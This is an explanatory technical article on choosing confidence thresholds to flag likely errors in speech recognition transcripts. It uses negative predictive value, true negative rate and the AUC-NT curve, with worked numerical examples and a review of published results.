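# Choosing confidence thresholds with negative predictive value and true negative rate when errors are rare

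## How a threshold turns confidence scores into an error detector

Many AI systems give each output a confidence score, usually between 0 and 1, that should be higher the more likely the output is to be right. A speech recogniser scores every word of a transcript, for example, and a program that reads medical scans scores every image. The simplest way to use the scores is to choose a threshold and flag every output that scores below it as probably wrong, so that a person or another program can check it. If the threshold is too low, most errors go unflagged, but raising it too far means that whoever does the checking spends most of the time on outputs that were right.

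Choosing a threshold gets harder as the system improves, because the few remaining errors are scattered among many correct outputs. For speech recognition, Wang, Soltau and colleagues (2021) proposed in *Word-level confidence estimation for RNN transducers* to plot negative predictive value against true negative rate and pick the threshold from that curve. Their intended application was medical transcription, where a misheard drug name can harm a patient and checking a long recording word by word is tedious. Both quantities need careful definition, since different fields use the same names for opposite things.

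### Where the scores come from

A modern speech recogniser builds words from tokens, which are word fragments or sometimes short whole words. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary and usually outputs the most likely one. Most confidence scores are calculated from that token's probability. *Identifying and Calibrating Overconfidence in Noisy Speech Recognition* (2025) uses this probability for Whisper, OpenAI's speech recognition model, which chooses among 51,865 tokens at each step.

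Token scores then have to be combined into word scores. *An evaluation of word-level confidence estimation for end-to-end automatic speech recognition* (2021) tries taking the sum, the average and the minimum of the tokens' log probabilities. The sum corresponds to the product of the probabilities, which is the probability of the whole token sequence. The minimum makes sense if one doubtful token should cast doubt on the word. Suppose a word consists of two tokens with probabilities 0.9 and 0.4. Their product is 0.36, their minimum 0.4 and their plain average 0.65, so a threshold of 0.5 flags the word if we use the product or the minimum, but not the average. *Pisets* (2026), which describes a Whisper-based system for transcribing lectures and interviews, reports that the minimum and the sum work about equally well and that both beat the mean. Wang and colleagues instead train a separate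 network of about 4 million parameters to predict from the sound and the tokens whether each word is correct.

A threshold of 0.7 therefore means different things in different systems, and it is even less meaningful when the scores are inflated. *Fast Entropy-Based Methods of Word-Level Confidence Estimation* (Laptev and Ginsburg, 2022) defines a model as overconfident when the median probability of its wrong predictions is above 0.9, and describes this as typical of overtrained models of two common designs. With such a model, even a threshold of 0.9 on the raw probabilities would miss more than half of the wrong predictions.

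Measuring how well the flags work also requires knowing which words are wrong. *Evaluating ASR Confidence Scores for Automated Error Detection in User-Assisted Correction Interfaces* (Kuhn, Kersken and Zimmermann, 2025) follows the usual procedure of aligning the output with a reference transcript using as few edits as possible. Matching words count as correct, and substituted or inserted words count as errors. The alignment can mislabel a correct word next to an error, though Kuhn and colleagues expect this to matter little in a large dataset. A word that the recogniser left out has no score, so no threshold can flag it. Kuhn and colleagues excluded 7,489 such omissions from 394,348 aligned pairs, and Laptev and Ginsburg also excluded theirs.

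This makes the error share, *e*, slightly different from the word error rate. The error share is the fraction of output words that are wrong, while the word error rate also counts omitted words and divides by the number of words in the reference.

### Four outcomes and four rates

In an invented example, a doctor dictates "the patient takes fifteen milligrams of Celexa daily" and the transcript reads "the patient takes fifty milligrams of Celebrex daily". Two words are wrong. The confidence scores are 0.62 for "takes", 0.55 for "fifty", 0.88 for "Celebrex", and above 0.9 for everything else. A threshold of 0.7 flags "takes" and "fifty".

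The convention, which goes with treating the score as a probability of being right, is that a correct word is a positive and an error is a negative. *Confidence Estimation for Attention-based Sequence-to-sequence Models for Speech Recognition* (2020) uses it when it sets the target score of a token to 1 if the token matches the reference and to 0 if it does not. Leaving a word unflagged amounts to predicting "positive", and flagging it amounts to predicting "negative". Each word then has one of four outcomes:

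| | Word is correct | Word is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Not flagged** | True positive (TP): "milligrams" and four others | False positive (FP): "Celebrex" |
| **Flagged** | False negative (FN): "takes" | True negative (TN): "fifty" |

The dangerous case in this sentence is "Celebrex", which is a different drug but has a high confidence score. The terminology takes some getting used to, because a true negative means the detector has caught an error.

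Four rates follow from the counts. The true negative rate is the fraction of all errors that the threshold catches:

$$\text{TNR} = \frac{TN}{TN + FP}$$

The false-flag rate is the fraction of correct words that it flags by mistake. Under this labelling its textbook name is the false negative rate:

$$\text{false-flag rate} = \frac{FN}{FN + TP}$$

Negative predictive value is the fraction of flagged words that really are errors:

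$$\text{NPV} = \frac{TN}{TN + FN}$$

And positive predictive value is the fraction of unflagged words that really are correct:

$$\text{PPV} = \frac{TP}{TP + FP}$$

TNR and NPV have the same numerator, the number of errors caught, but different denominators. *Predictive Value Generalization Bounds* (Vemuri and Srebro, 2020) expresses such rates as conditional probabilities. In those terms, TNR is the probability that a wrong word falls below the threshold, and NPV is the probability that a word below the threshold is wrong. NPV matters to an editor looking at a highlighted word, while TNR matters when the editor is worried about errors the highlighting missed.

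Bayes' rule connects the two. Applied to a flagged word, it reads

$$P(\text{wrong} \mid \text{flagged}) = \frac{P(\text{flagged} \mid \text{wrong})\,P(\text{wrong})}{P(\text{flagged})}$$

The left side is NPV. In the numerator, the first factor is TNR and the second is the error share *e*. The denominator covers both ways in which a word can end up with a flag. It can be wrong and caught, which happens to a share *e* · TNR of all words, or correct and flagged anyway, which happens to a share (1 − *e*) · false-flag rate. So

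$$\text{NPV} = \frac{e \cdot \text{TNR}}{e \cdot \text{TNR} + (1-e)\cdot \text{false-flag rate}}$$

When *e* is small, the false-flag rate has a weight close to 1 and TNR has a weight close to 0. A low false-flag rate can therefore produce more flags on correct words than a high TNR produces on errors.

### An example with 10,000 words

The figures below are invented to keep the arithmetic simple. A transcript has 10,000 words, of which 500 are wrong, so the error rate *e* is 0.05. Each row gives one operating point, which is a threshold and the rates it produces.

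| Threshold | Errors flagged (of 500) | Correct words flagged (of 9,500) | TNR | False-flag rate | NPV | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 100 | 25 | 0.20 | 0.003 | 0.80 | 0.96 |
| 0.5 | 200 | 133 | 0.40 | 0.014 | 0.60 | 0.97 |
| 0.7 | 300 | 475 | 0.60 | 0.050 | 0.39 | 0.98 |
| 0.9 | 400 | 1,425 | 0.80 | 0.150 | 0.22 | 0.99 |
| 0.97 | 450 | 2,850 | 0.90 | 0.300 | 0.14 | 0.99 |

A threshold of 0.7 flags 300 of the 500 errors and misses the other 200, so TNR is 300/500 = 0.60. It also flags 475 of the 9,500 correct words, a false-flag rate of 475/9,500 = 0.05. Of the 775 flagged words, 300 are errors, so NPV is 300/775 = 0.39. Of the 9,225 unflagged words, 9,025 are correct, so PPV is 9,025/9,225 = 0.98. The Bayes formula gives the same NPV from the rates alone, as (0.05 × 0.60)/(0.05 × 0.60 + 0.95 × 0.05) = 0.39.

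So a detector that catches most errors and wrongly flags only one correct word in twenty still produces more false flags than real ones.

The reason is easier to see in odds. Before any flagging, the odds that a word is wrong are 500 to 9,500, or 1 to 19. A flag multiplies those odds by TNR divided by the false-flag rate, which Altman and Bland (1994) call the likelihood ratio in *Statistics Notes*. At a threshold of 0.7, the ratio is 0.60/0.05 = 12, so the odds become 12 to 19, which again gives a probability of 12/31, or 0.39. For at least half of the flags to be real errors, the likelihood ratio must be at least 19. The thresholds of 0.3 and 0.5 meet this requirement, but at 0.97 the ratio has dropped to 3.

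Going down the table, each additional error caught comes with more false flags. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.7 catches another 100 errors and adds 342 false flags, while raising it from 0.7 to 0.9 catches another 100 and adds 950.

Real recognisers can produce similar values. Kuhn and colleagues ran nine of them on English recordings and found, in the terms used above, average NPVs between 0.41 and 0.55 and average TNRs between 0.36 and 0.64. If anything, these figures are optimistic, because the researchers used the correct answers to choose the best threshold for each transcript.

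### The naming trap

Readers who know these terms from medicine will expect NPV to be high. It usually is in medicine, because the positive class is the disease, and the disease is usually rare among the people tested. NPV is then the share of patients with a negative result who are healthy. Altman and Bland point out that the rarer the condition, the surer one can be that a negative result is right. Much of that certainty comes from the rarity of the condition rather than from the test. If 3 patients in 100 have a disease, a test that declares everybody healthy has an NPV of 0.97. *Questioning the “SPIN and SNOUT” rule in clinical testing* warns that when a condition is rare, a test with low sensitivity, one that misses many of the sick, can still have an acceptable NPV.

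*ESR Essentials*, a guide for radiologists (Klontzas, Groot Lipman et al., 2025), gives a realistic example. A program looks for blood clots in the lungs on scans that doctors ordered for other reasons, in a hospital where 3% of patients have a clot. It finds 94% of the clots and correctly clears 95% of the patients without one. Its NPV is 99.8%, but its PPV is only 37%, which means that 63% of its alarms are false.

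In the transcript, errors are rare and count as negatives, so NPV here corresponds to PPV in the hospital example. With the clot program's figures (*e* = 0.03, TNR = 0.94 and a false-flag rate of 0.05), the transcript's formula gives an NPV of 0.37. PPV is now easy to keep high. In the table it never falls below 0.96, even at the threshold that misses four errors in five, and it would be 0.95 with no flags at all.

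| Question | Correct output is the positive | Error or disease is the positive |
|---|---|---|
| What share of errors get a flag? | TNR | Sensitivity, recall, true positive rate |
| What share of flags are real errors? | NPV | PPV, precision |
| What share of correct outputs get a flag? | False negative rate (false-flag rate) | False positive rate, 1 − specificity |
| What share of unflagged outputs are correct? | PPV | NPV |

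The swap changes what it means to choose a threshold "on NPV". *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* (Monaghan, Rahman and colleagues, 2021) describes a study of 2,162 men in which researchers set the cut-off of a prostate cancer test to give an NPV of 95%. They wanted to avoid missing cancer in men who would skip a biopsy because of the test, and only 10 of the 273 men below the cut-off had significant cancer. However, 1,400 of the 1,663 men without significant cancer were above the cut-off and would have had a biopsy. A speech engineer who requires a high NPV has nearly the opposite aim, because the engineer wants flags that are likely to be real errors and accepts missing other errors to get them.

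Papers on speech recognition do not all use the same labels, and even careful ones make mistakes. Kuhn and colleagues treat errors as the positives, so their "false positives" are correct words that were highlighted. Wang and colleagues at one point reverse the terms, likening NPV to "negative recall" and TNR to "negative precision", but they get them right in their discussion. Laptev and Ginsburg avoid the confusion by describing the NPV–TNR curve in terms of a precision-recall curve with errors as the positives.

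### Curves and calibration

A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows the whole range of thresholds, not just the five in the table. It plots the share of errors flagged on the vertical axis against the share of correct words flagged, or false-flag rate, on the horizontal axis. Neither axis shows the error share *e*. In the example, the curve passes through (0.003, 0.20), (0.014, 0.40), (0.05, 0.60), (0.15, 0.80) and (0.30, 0.90). Flagging words at random would give a straight diagonal from (0, 0) to (1, 1).

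The precision-recall curve plots the fraction of flags that are right against the fraction of the sought class that the flags catch. With errors as the sought class, this is the NPV–TNR curve, and the same five thresholds give the points (0.20, 0.80), (0.40, 0.60), (0.60, 0.39), (0.80, 0.22) and (0.90, 0.14), with TNR on the horizontal axis. Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015) explain in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot* that random flagging gives a flat line whose height equals the share of the sought class in the data, which is 0.05 here. If correct words are the sought class, the flat line sits at 0.95, so readers need to know which class a paper uses. Saito and Rehmsmeier also note that every point on an ROC curve corresponds to exactly one point on the precision-recall curve for the same data. The Bayes formula converts one to the other once *e* is known. Researchers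 often summarize either curve by the area under it.

Calibration is a separate property. Scores are calibrated if they match the observed frequency of being correct, so that 80% of the words with a score of 0.8 are right. The invented scores above are a little too low between 0.5 and 0.7, where 342 of the 442 words, or 77%, are correct. Real recognisers more often give scores that are too high. Neither curve shows whether the scores are calibrated, because both depend only on how the scores rank the words. Squaring every score in the example and moving the threshold from 0.7 to 0.49 would flag the same 775 words, although a given score would then correspond to a different chance of being correct. Calibration matters when someone wants to read a threshold as a probability, for example to set it at 0.7 because a 30% chance of error is worth a second look.

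## The case for choosing thresholds on NPV and TNR

Someone looking for misrecognised words in a transcript wants the flags to catch many of the errors, which TNR measures, and wants most of the flagged words to be real errors, which NPV measures. Wang and colleagues argue that users should therefore pick a threshold from the curve that plots NPV against TNR. They think the two curves researchers usually report, the ROC curve and the precision-recall curve for correct words, give too optimistic a picture. The same four researchers made the point more briefly earlier that year in *Understanding Medical Conversations* (Soltau, Wang and colleagues, 2021). There they describe confidence scores as one of the most requested features in medical speech recognition, and call the NPV–TNR curve the most pertinent one for picking a threshold because recognisers now get far more words right than wrong.

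The usual precision-recall curve treats correct words as the positive class, which leaves little room to tell good confidence scores from useless ones when errors are rare. In the 10,000-word transcript, where 5% of the words are wrong, random flagging gives an area under the curve of 0.95, so any better result must fall between 0.95 and 1. With errors as the positive class, random flagging gives 0.05, which leaves a range of 0.05 to 1.

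The case against the ROC curve has to be a different one. Wang and colleagues say that correct words disproportionately influence both areas, but this isn't quite right for the ROC area, which is the probability that a randomly chosen correct word scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. Neither class dominates it. The difficulty for someone choosing a threshold lies in the horizontal axis, which divides the false flags by the very large number of correct words. Rearranging the Bayes formula shows what a minimum NPV of *q* requires:

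$$\frac{\text{TNR}}{\text{false-flag rate}} \ge \frac{q}{1-q}\cdot\frac{1-e}{e}$$

For *q* = 0.5 and *e* = 0.05, the right side is 19, as before. On an ROC plot, this is a line from the origin with slope 19, and all the acceptable operating points lie in the sliver between it and the vertical axis. With an error share of 1%, the slope is 99. A reader who knows *e* can therefore find the acceptable points on the ROC curve, but they are very hard to read off.

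### The dictation experiments

Wang and colleagues tested their confidence model using a collection of about 5,000 hours of medical dictation from some 4,000 speakers, in specialties from radiology to psychiatry. They kept 56 hours for testing, and no speaker appeared in both the training and the test recordings. The dictation is hard for a recogniser to transcribe because it contains abbreviations such as "a1c", readings such as "120/70" and spoken formatting commands such as "next paragraph". The recogniser's word error rate was 10.8% on the development recordings. The evaluation covered all of the recogniser's output, including punctuation and capital letters.

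Their recogniser is a recurrent neural network transducer, which produces each token at an identifiable moment in the audio. For each token, the confidence model takes the recogniser's internal representation of the sound around that moment and adds a representation of the token itself. It then passes the whole sequence through transformer layers so that neighbouring tokens can influence the score. A narrow window worked best, with an AUC-NT of 0.61 for three frames of audio and 0.53 when the model could attend to all the frames.

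The training labels needed care because a wrong word can consist mostly of tokens that match the reference. An earlier method put the word's label only on its last token. Wang and colleagues put it on every token, which gave the model more examples of errors to learn from, and averaged the token scores to score the word. This raised AUC-NT from 0.58 to 0.61.

The table shows most of their dictation results.

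| Source of the confidence score | Precision-recall area, correct words | ROC area | AUC-NT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recogniser's raw probabilities | 0.95 | 0.65 | 0.14 |
| Raw probabilities corrected with a lookup table | 0.95 | 0.65 | 0.14 |
| Recogniser trained with some of its previous words masked | 0.95 | 0.69 | 0.22 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.96 | 0.74 | 0.28 |
| Confidence model that ignores neighbouring tokens | 0.98 | 0.84 | 0.37 |
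| Confidence model with sound features only | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.54 |
| Full confidence model (transformer) | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.61 |

Between the first row and the last, the correct-word area rises by 0.04 while AUC-NT more than quadruples. Judging by the word error rate, probably about a tenth of the words were wrong, so random flagging would give an AUC-NT of about 0.1 and a correct-word area of about 0.9. The raw probabilities had an AUC-NT of 0.14, hardly better than chance at picking out errors, although their correct-word area of 0.95 would look excellent on its own.

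The ROC area works better here than the argument suggests. It rises from 0.65 to 0.92 and ranks the methods in nearly the same order as AUC-NT. The one exception is a variant trained with a word-level loss, which is not in the table. Its ROC area of 0.90 is lower than the sound-only model's, but its AUC-NT of 0.58 is higher. The ROC area also varies less among the best methods. Adding the token features raises it only from 0.91 to 0.92, while AUC-NT rises from 0.54 to 0.61. On these data, the case against the correct-word area is strong, but the case against the ROC area is fairly weak. The correct-word area was just as uninformative for the eight recogniser set-ups that Wang and colleagues tried on medical conversations.

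Wang and colleagues also tried to address the shortage of errors during training. Focal loss, a training objective that here gives wrong words more influence, raised AUC-NT only from 0.61 to 0.62 and the ROC area from 0.92 to 0.93. Tripling the confidence model's training data, by running the recogniser on more recordings, made training more stable and raised normalised cross-entropy (NCE) from 0.37 to 0.40. NCE measures how much the scores reduce uncertainty about whether each word is right. It is 1 for perfect scores and 0 for scores that repeat the overall share of correct words. Neither remedy came close to solving the problem, and they say that picking an operating point for error detection is still challenging.

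The paper has other errors besides the reversed terms mentioned earlier. The text gives temperature scaling an NCE of 0.7, but the results table gives 0.07. The table must be right, since 0.7 would be far better than the 0.40 of the paper's best model. In the table that compares window sizes, the headings for the precision-recall and ROC areas are swapped. None of these errors affects the AUC-NT figures.

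### Why temperature scaling can change the order of words

Temperature scaling doubled AUC-NT from 0.14 to 0.28. This may seem odd, because researchers mostly use the method to correct scores that are too high across the board, and the NPV–TNR curve depends only on the order of the scores. As expected, the lookup table, which replaces each score with a better calibrated one, raised NCE from 0.01 to 0.07 without changing AUC-NT.

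The difference is that temperature scaling intervenes earlier in the calculation. A recogniser first computes a number called a logit for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function then exponentiates the logits and divides each result by the total, which turns them into probabilities. Temperature scaling divides all the logits by a constant *T* before this step, and a *T* above 1 makes the probabilities more even. The top token's probability becomes

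$$s_T = \frac{1}{1 + \sum_j r_j^{1/T}}$$

where *r<sub>j</sub>* is the unscaled probability of rival token *j* divided by that of the top token. The new score therefore depends on how the remaining probability is spread among the rivals, and two outputs with similar scores can have very different rivals.

Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, give an example with three options. One output has probabilities of about 0.58, 0.21 and 0.21, and another has 0.51, 0.46 and 0.03. The first has the higher confidence before scaling, but at *T* = 3 the second does, with a top probability of 0.43 against 0.41. The order has already reversed at *T* = 2, the value that Wang and colleagues used, where the formula gives 0.45 for the first and 0.46 for the second. This happens because scaling raises the first output's two weaker options considerably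 relative to its top option, but barely changes the ratio between the second output's top two, which were already close. *Rethinking Calibration for Early-Exit Neural Networks* (2025) has a similar example in which the order of three images changes between *T* = 0.3 and *T* = 1, and again between *T* = 1 and *T* = 3.

Rabanser and Papernot nonetheless expect such swaps to be rare, because two outputs have equal confidence only at isolated temperatures. That reason seems insufficient. Once two outputs have changed places, they stay that way unless their scores cross again, so a swap only requires a tie at some temperature between 1 and the chosen one. Their experiments are better evidence. On CIFAR-100, a standard image classification dataset, temperature scaling improved calibration and left the ranking about as good as before.

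In speech recognition, the order can also change because word scores combine several token scores. Suppose one word has two tokens with probabilities 0.999 and 0.50, and another has two tokens at 0.78. Their averages are 0.75 and 0.78. If each token has only one serious alternative, temperature scaling with *T* = 2 changes the averages to 0.73 and 0.65, so the first word now scores higher. The main recogniser of Wang and colleagues spelled words out letter by letter, so its word averages usually covered several tokens.

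Wang and colleagues do not say which effect was at work, and a doubling is unusual. In *An evaluation of word-level confidence estimation for end-to-end automatic speech recognition*, temperature scaling raised the same area on TED talks only from 0.400 to 0.409 when the score was the sum of the tokens' log probabilities. The gain was larger, from 0.350 to 0.422, when the score was based on entropy, which measures how evenly the probability is spread over the vocabulary. My best guess is that the raw probabilities in the dictation system were so skewed that almost any softening helped.

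### An older curve under a new name

Researchers were treating errors as the class to detect well before 2021. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) tested how well a classifier's top probability separates its right answers from its wrong ones. Since the area under the precision-recall curve depends on which class counts as positive, they reported it both ways. For errors, they labelled the errors as positive and multiplied every score by −1 so that the least confident outputs came first, which produces exactly the NPV–TNR curve.

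Hendrycks and Gimpel also printed the area that random scores would achieve, which makes their results easy to interpret. For a classifier of handwritten digits that got 1.7% of its answers wrong, the area for correct answers was 1.00 after rounding, against 0.98 for random scores. The area for errors was 0.48, against 0.017. For a program that labelled the parts of speech in newspaper text and got 3.7% of them wrong, the area for correct answers was again 1.00, against 0.96 for random scores, and the area for errors was 0.51, against 0.037. They advise reporting the classifier's accuracy alongside these areas, because a classifier that is always wrong gets a perfect area for errors.

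The measure has since become routine in work on misclassified images. *Average of Pruning* (2023) lists it as "AUPR-Err" and treats errors as the positive class because they are what the user wants to detect. In speech recognition, *An evaluation of word-level confidence estimation* reported both versions in the same year as Wang and colleagues. On the clean test recordings of LibriSpeech, a collection of read audiobooks, summed log probabilities had an area of 0.992 for correct words and 0.216 for errors. Laptev and Ginsburg later copied the 0.216 unchanged into the AUC-NT column of their results.

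Wang and colleagues cite neither of these predecessors. They add the idea that users should look at the curve itself and choose an operating point on it. Earlier work mostly used the area under the curve to compare scoring methods.

### What the correct-word area misses

The clearest evidence for switching classes comes from Aggarwal, Nair and colleagues (2025), in *Adopting Whisper for Confidence Estimation*. They transcribed nine test sets with the large version of Whisper and compared four ways of scoring the words. One was the lowest token probability in each word. Another was an existing type of confidence module, a separate network that works on the recogniser's outputs and internal states. The other two were copies of Whisper, one tiny and one large, retrained to produce confidence scores from the audio and the finished transcript. They reported the area under the precision-recall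 curve for both classes because Whisper makes so few errors.

The table shows two of the test sets, LibriSpeech-clean (word error rate 2.6%) and VoxPopuli, which consists of speeches in the European Parliament (7.1%).

| Scoring method | LibriSpeech-clean, correct words | LibriSpeech-clean, errors | VoxPopuli, correct words | VoxPopuli, errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 0.992 | 0.204 | 0.980 | 0.220 |
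| Confidence module | 0.993 | 0.357 | 0.977 | 0.279 |
| Retrained Whisper, tiny | 0.996 | 0.580 | 0.978 | 0.345 |
| Retrained Whisper, large | 0.997 | 0.643 | 0.983 | 0.423 |

On LibriSpeech-clean, the area for correct words varies by only 0.005 across the four methods, while the area for errors more than triples. Both areas rank the methods in the same order, so a reader would choose the same method with either. On VoxPopuli the rankings differ. Plain token probabilities score higher than both the confidence module and the tiny Whisper on the area for correct words, but lower than both on the area for errors. Token probabilities also have narrowly the highest ROC area of the three, at 0.736 against 0.733 for the tiny Whisper. A method can therefore be better at the bottom of the ranking, where words are flagged, without being better overall.

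Laptev and Ginsburg found a similar disagreement. With one of their recognisers on LibriSpeech-clean, switching from one entropy-based score to another lowered the ROC area from 0.749 to 0.725 but raised AUC-NT from 0.13 to 0.20. The correct-word area stayed at 0.991.

The choice of class matters less when errors are common. Aggarwal and colleagues tested on Chime6, a set of noisy dinner-party recordings on which Whisper's word error rate is 25.5%. The area for correct words rose from 0.856 with the weakest raw scores to 0.953 with the large retrained model, a clear improvement. The area for errors rose from 0.533 to 0.811.

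Some researchers have already paired the correct-word area with a more sensitive figure, the equal error rate. *Improving Confidence Estimation on Out-of-Domain Data for End-to-End Speech Recognition* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) reports that a trained confidence module raised the area on LibriSpeech-clean from 0.993 to 0.996 and cut the equal error rate from 21.6% to 16.4%. This rate is measured at the threshold where the share of errors missed equals the share of correct words flagged. That threshold would be a poor choice for an editor. If the error share is close to the word error rate of 2.7%, a TNR of 0.836 and a false-flag rate of 0.164 give an NPV of about 0.12, which means that roughly one flag in eight marks a real error.

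*How Reliable are Confidence Estimators for Large Reasoning Models?* (2026) defines TNR as this report does, but still computes the area under the precision-recall curve for correct answers and recommends it when the classes are unbalanced. That advice holds only if the rare class is the one being detected. When a model is usually right, errors are the rare class, so the area for correct answers is less informative than the area for errors.

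Jia and Van hamme (2026), in *Leveraging Beam Search Information for Confidence Estimation in E2E ASR*, cite Wang and colleagues but report no area for errors. Their correct-word areas on LibriSpeech lie between 0.994 and 0.996 for all five methods in the main comparison of word scores. They prefer the maximum calibration error, the largest gap between stated confidence and observed accuracy in any group of words with similar scores, because a small group of badly misjudged words can do serious harm once someone applies a threshold. Their method cuts this gap from 17.9% to 8.2%, but its ROC area is 0.899, against 0.931 for the raw probabilities. An editor looking for errors would need to know whether the ranking also got worse among the lowest scores, and neither calibration nor the correct-word area shows this.

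### Picking the operating point

Wang and colleagues leave open how a user should choose a point on the curve. In practice the procedure can go as follows.

1. Collect outputs that played no part in training the recogniser or the confidence model, and label each one correct or wrong.
2. Sort them by confidence, lowest first.
3. Raise the threshold one score at a time, counting the errors and the correct outputs below it, and compute NPV and TNR at each step.
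4. Fix a minimum for one of the two rates and pick the threshold that gives the best value of the other, or pick the threshold that maximises a combination of both.

The 10,000-word example, with its five thresholds, shows how much depends on the last step. The two right-hand columns are explained below.

| Threshold | Flags | NPV | TNR | F1 for errors | F1 for correct words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
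| 0.3 | 125 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.32 | 0.978 |
| 0.5 | 333 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.48 | 0.977 |
| 0.7 | 775 | 0.39 | 0.60 | 0.47 | 0.964 |
| 0.9 | 1,825 | 0.22 | 0.80 | 0.34 | 0.914 |
| 0.97 | 3,300 | 0.14 | 0.90 | 0.24 | 0.821 |

Suppose the editors will accept at most one false flag for every real error, so the minimum NPV is 0.5. Thresholds of 0.3 and 0.5 both meet it, and 0.5 has the higher TNR, so the editors get 333 flags that catch 200 of the 500 errors. TNR never falls as the threshold rises, so choosing the highest TNR always means taking the highest threshold that meets the minimum NPV. NPV can jump up and down at the lowest thresholds, where it is calculated from only a few flags, so a program that searches upward and stops at the first threshold that misses the minimum may stop too early.

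A hospital might instead insist on catching at least 80% of the errors. Thresholds of 0.9 and 0.97 both meet this requirement, and 0.9 has the higher NPV. At 0.9, staff would check 1,825 flagged words to find 400 errors, or about 4.6 words per error. No threshold in the table gives both a TNR of at least 0.8 and an NPV of at least 0.5, so a hospital that wants both needs a better confidence score or a weaker requirement. The curve is probably most useful for showing this before anyone starts checking words.

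One weakness of a minimum NPV is that it applies to the average flag. With a minimum of 0.35, the rule would pick a threshold of 0.7, where 39% of the flags are real errors. But moving from 0.5 to 0.7 adds 442 flags, only 100 of which (23%) are real errors, and the editors may not think these extra flags are worth their time. A threshold derived from the costs of checking a flag and of missing an error accounts for whether the extra flags are worth checking.

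Users who have no particular minimum in mind often maximise F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. With errors as the class sought, it is

$$F_1 = \frac{2\cdot\text{NPV}\cdot\text{TNR}}{\text{NPV}+\text{TNR}} = \frac{2\,TN}{2\,TN + FN + FP}$$

The harmonic mean stays close to the smaller of the two rates, so a threshold can't score well if either rate is low. In the example, the highest harmonic mean is 0.48, at a threshold of 0.5.

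The choice of positive class matters for F1 as much as it does for the area. *Grounded or Guessing?* (2026), which deals with confidence in models that answer questions about images, defines F1 with correct answers as the positives and notes that it then ignores true negatives, which are the errors the threshold catches. In the transcript, this version of F1 is highest at 0.3, the threshold that misses 400 of the 500 errors. If nothing were flagged, it would still be 0.974, higher than at a threshold of 0.7.

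F1 for errors avoids that problem, but it gives NPV and TNR equal importance whether or not the user does. F1 is almost the same at a threshold of 0.5 (0.48) as at 0.7 (0.47), but editors choosing between those thresholds must decide whether finding another 100 errors is worth checking another 442 words.

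## How the NPV–TNR curve is reduced to a number

Editors who work with a single confidence score can look at its whole NPV–TNR curve and pick a threshold. Researchers who compare a dozen scores usually want one number for each, and F1 won't do if they don't yet know which threshold the editors will want. Most use the area under the curve, which Wang and colleagues call AUC-NT:

$$\text{AUC-NT} = \int_0^1 \text{NPV}(t)\,dt$$

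Here NPV(*t*) is the NPV at the threshold where TNR equals *t*. A score that ranks every error below every correct word has an area of 1. More generally, *Area under the Precision-Recall Curve* (Boyd, Eng and Page, 2013) interprets the area as the expected share of flagged words that are errors when the threshold is set just high enough to flag a randomly chosen error.

### Average precision by hand

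A test set gives separate points rather than a smooth curve, so the integral has to become a sum. The most common version is average precision. Going through the thresholds from low to high, it multiplies each increase in TNR by the NPV at the new threshold:

$$\text{AP} = \sum_n (\text{TNR}_n - \text{TNR}_{n-1})\,\text{NPV}_n$$

If every word has a different score and each score serves as a threshold, average precision is the mean of the NPVs measured at the errors' scores. In the doctor's sentence from the beginning, the three lowest scores belong to "fifty" (wrong), "takes" (correct) and "Celebrex" (wrong). NPV is 1/1 when the threshold reaches the score of "fifty" and 2/3 when it reaches the score of "Celebrex", so average precision is (1 + 0.67)/2 = 0.83.

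The 10,000-word transcript needs one more row, for a threshold so high that it flags everything.

| Threshold | TNR | Increase in TNR | NPV | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.800 | 0.160 |
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.601 | 0.120 |
| 0.7 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.387 | 0.077 |
| 0.9 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.219 | 0.044 |
| 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.136 | 0.014 |
| Flag everything | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.050 | 0.005 |

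The products add up to 0.42. The same thresholds give an ROC area of about 0.88 and, with correct words as the positive class, an average precision of about 0.99.

Two thirds of the 0.42 comes from the first two rows, by which point only 40% of the errors fall below the threshold. Average precision depends mostly on how many of the words with the lowest confidence are errors. *The Relationship Between Precision-Recall and ROC Curves* (Davis and Goadrich, 2006) gives an extreme example with 20 items of the sought class among 2,000 others. One ranking places over half of the 20 near the top and has a precision-recall area of 0.514. Another has a precision-recall area of only 0.038, although its ROC area is higher, at 0.875 against 0.813.

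### Why straight lines give the wrong area

Joining the points of an NPV–TNR curve with straight lines usually overestimates the area under it, although the same method is correct for an ROC curve.

Suppose someone applies the threshold of 0.7 to a random half of the words and 0.9 to the other half. On average, this flags 350 errors and 950 correct words. TNR is then 0.70, halfway between the TNRs of the two thresholds, but NPV is 350/1,300 = 0.27, while a straight line between the two points would give 0.30. The threshold of 0.9 produces more than twice as many flags as 0.7, so its false flags count for more in the combined NPV.

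Davis and Goadrich therefore interpolate between the counts. From 0.7 to 0.9, the number of errors caught rises by 100 and the number of false flags by 950, so each additional error brings 9.5 false flags. Adding errors one at a time at this rate and recalculating NPV gives a curve that lies below the straight line. The gap can be large when the points are far apart. In another of their examples, a curve has a single point with a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.02, and the class being sought makes up less than 1% of the data. Interpolating between the counts gives an area of 0.031, while a straight line gives 0.50.

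In the transcript the differences are smaller but still noticeable. The step sum gives 0.42 and interpolation between the counts gives 0.47. Joining the points with straight lines gives 0.49 if the curve starts at the height of its first point, and 0.51 if it starts at an NPV of 1. The step sum is low because it applies the NPV at the end of each interval to the whole interval. With thousands of different scores, the intervals become tiny and the methods give nearly the same result, but the results can differ a lot when there are few errors or many words share a score.

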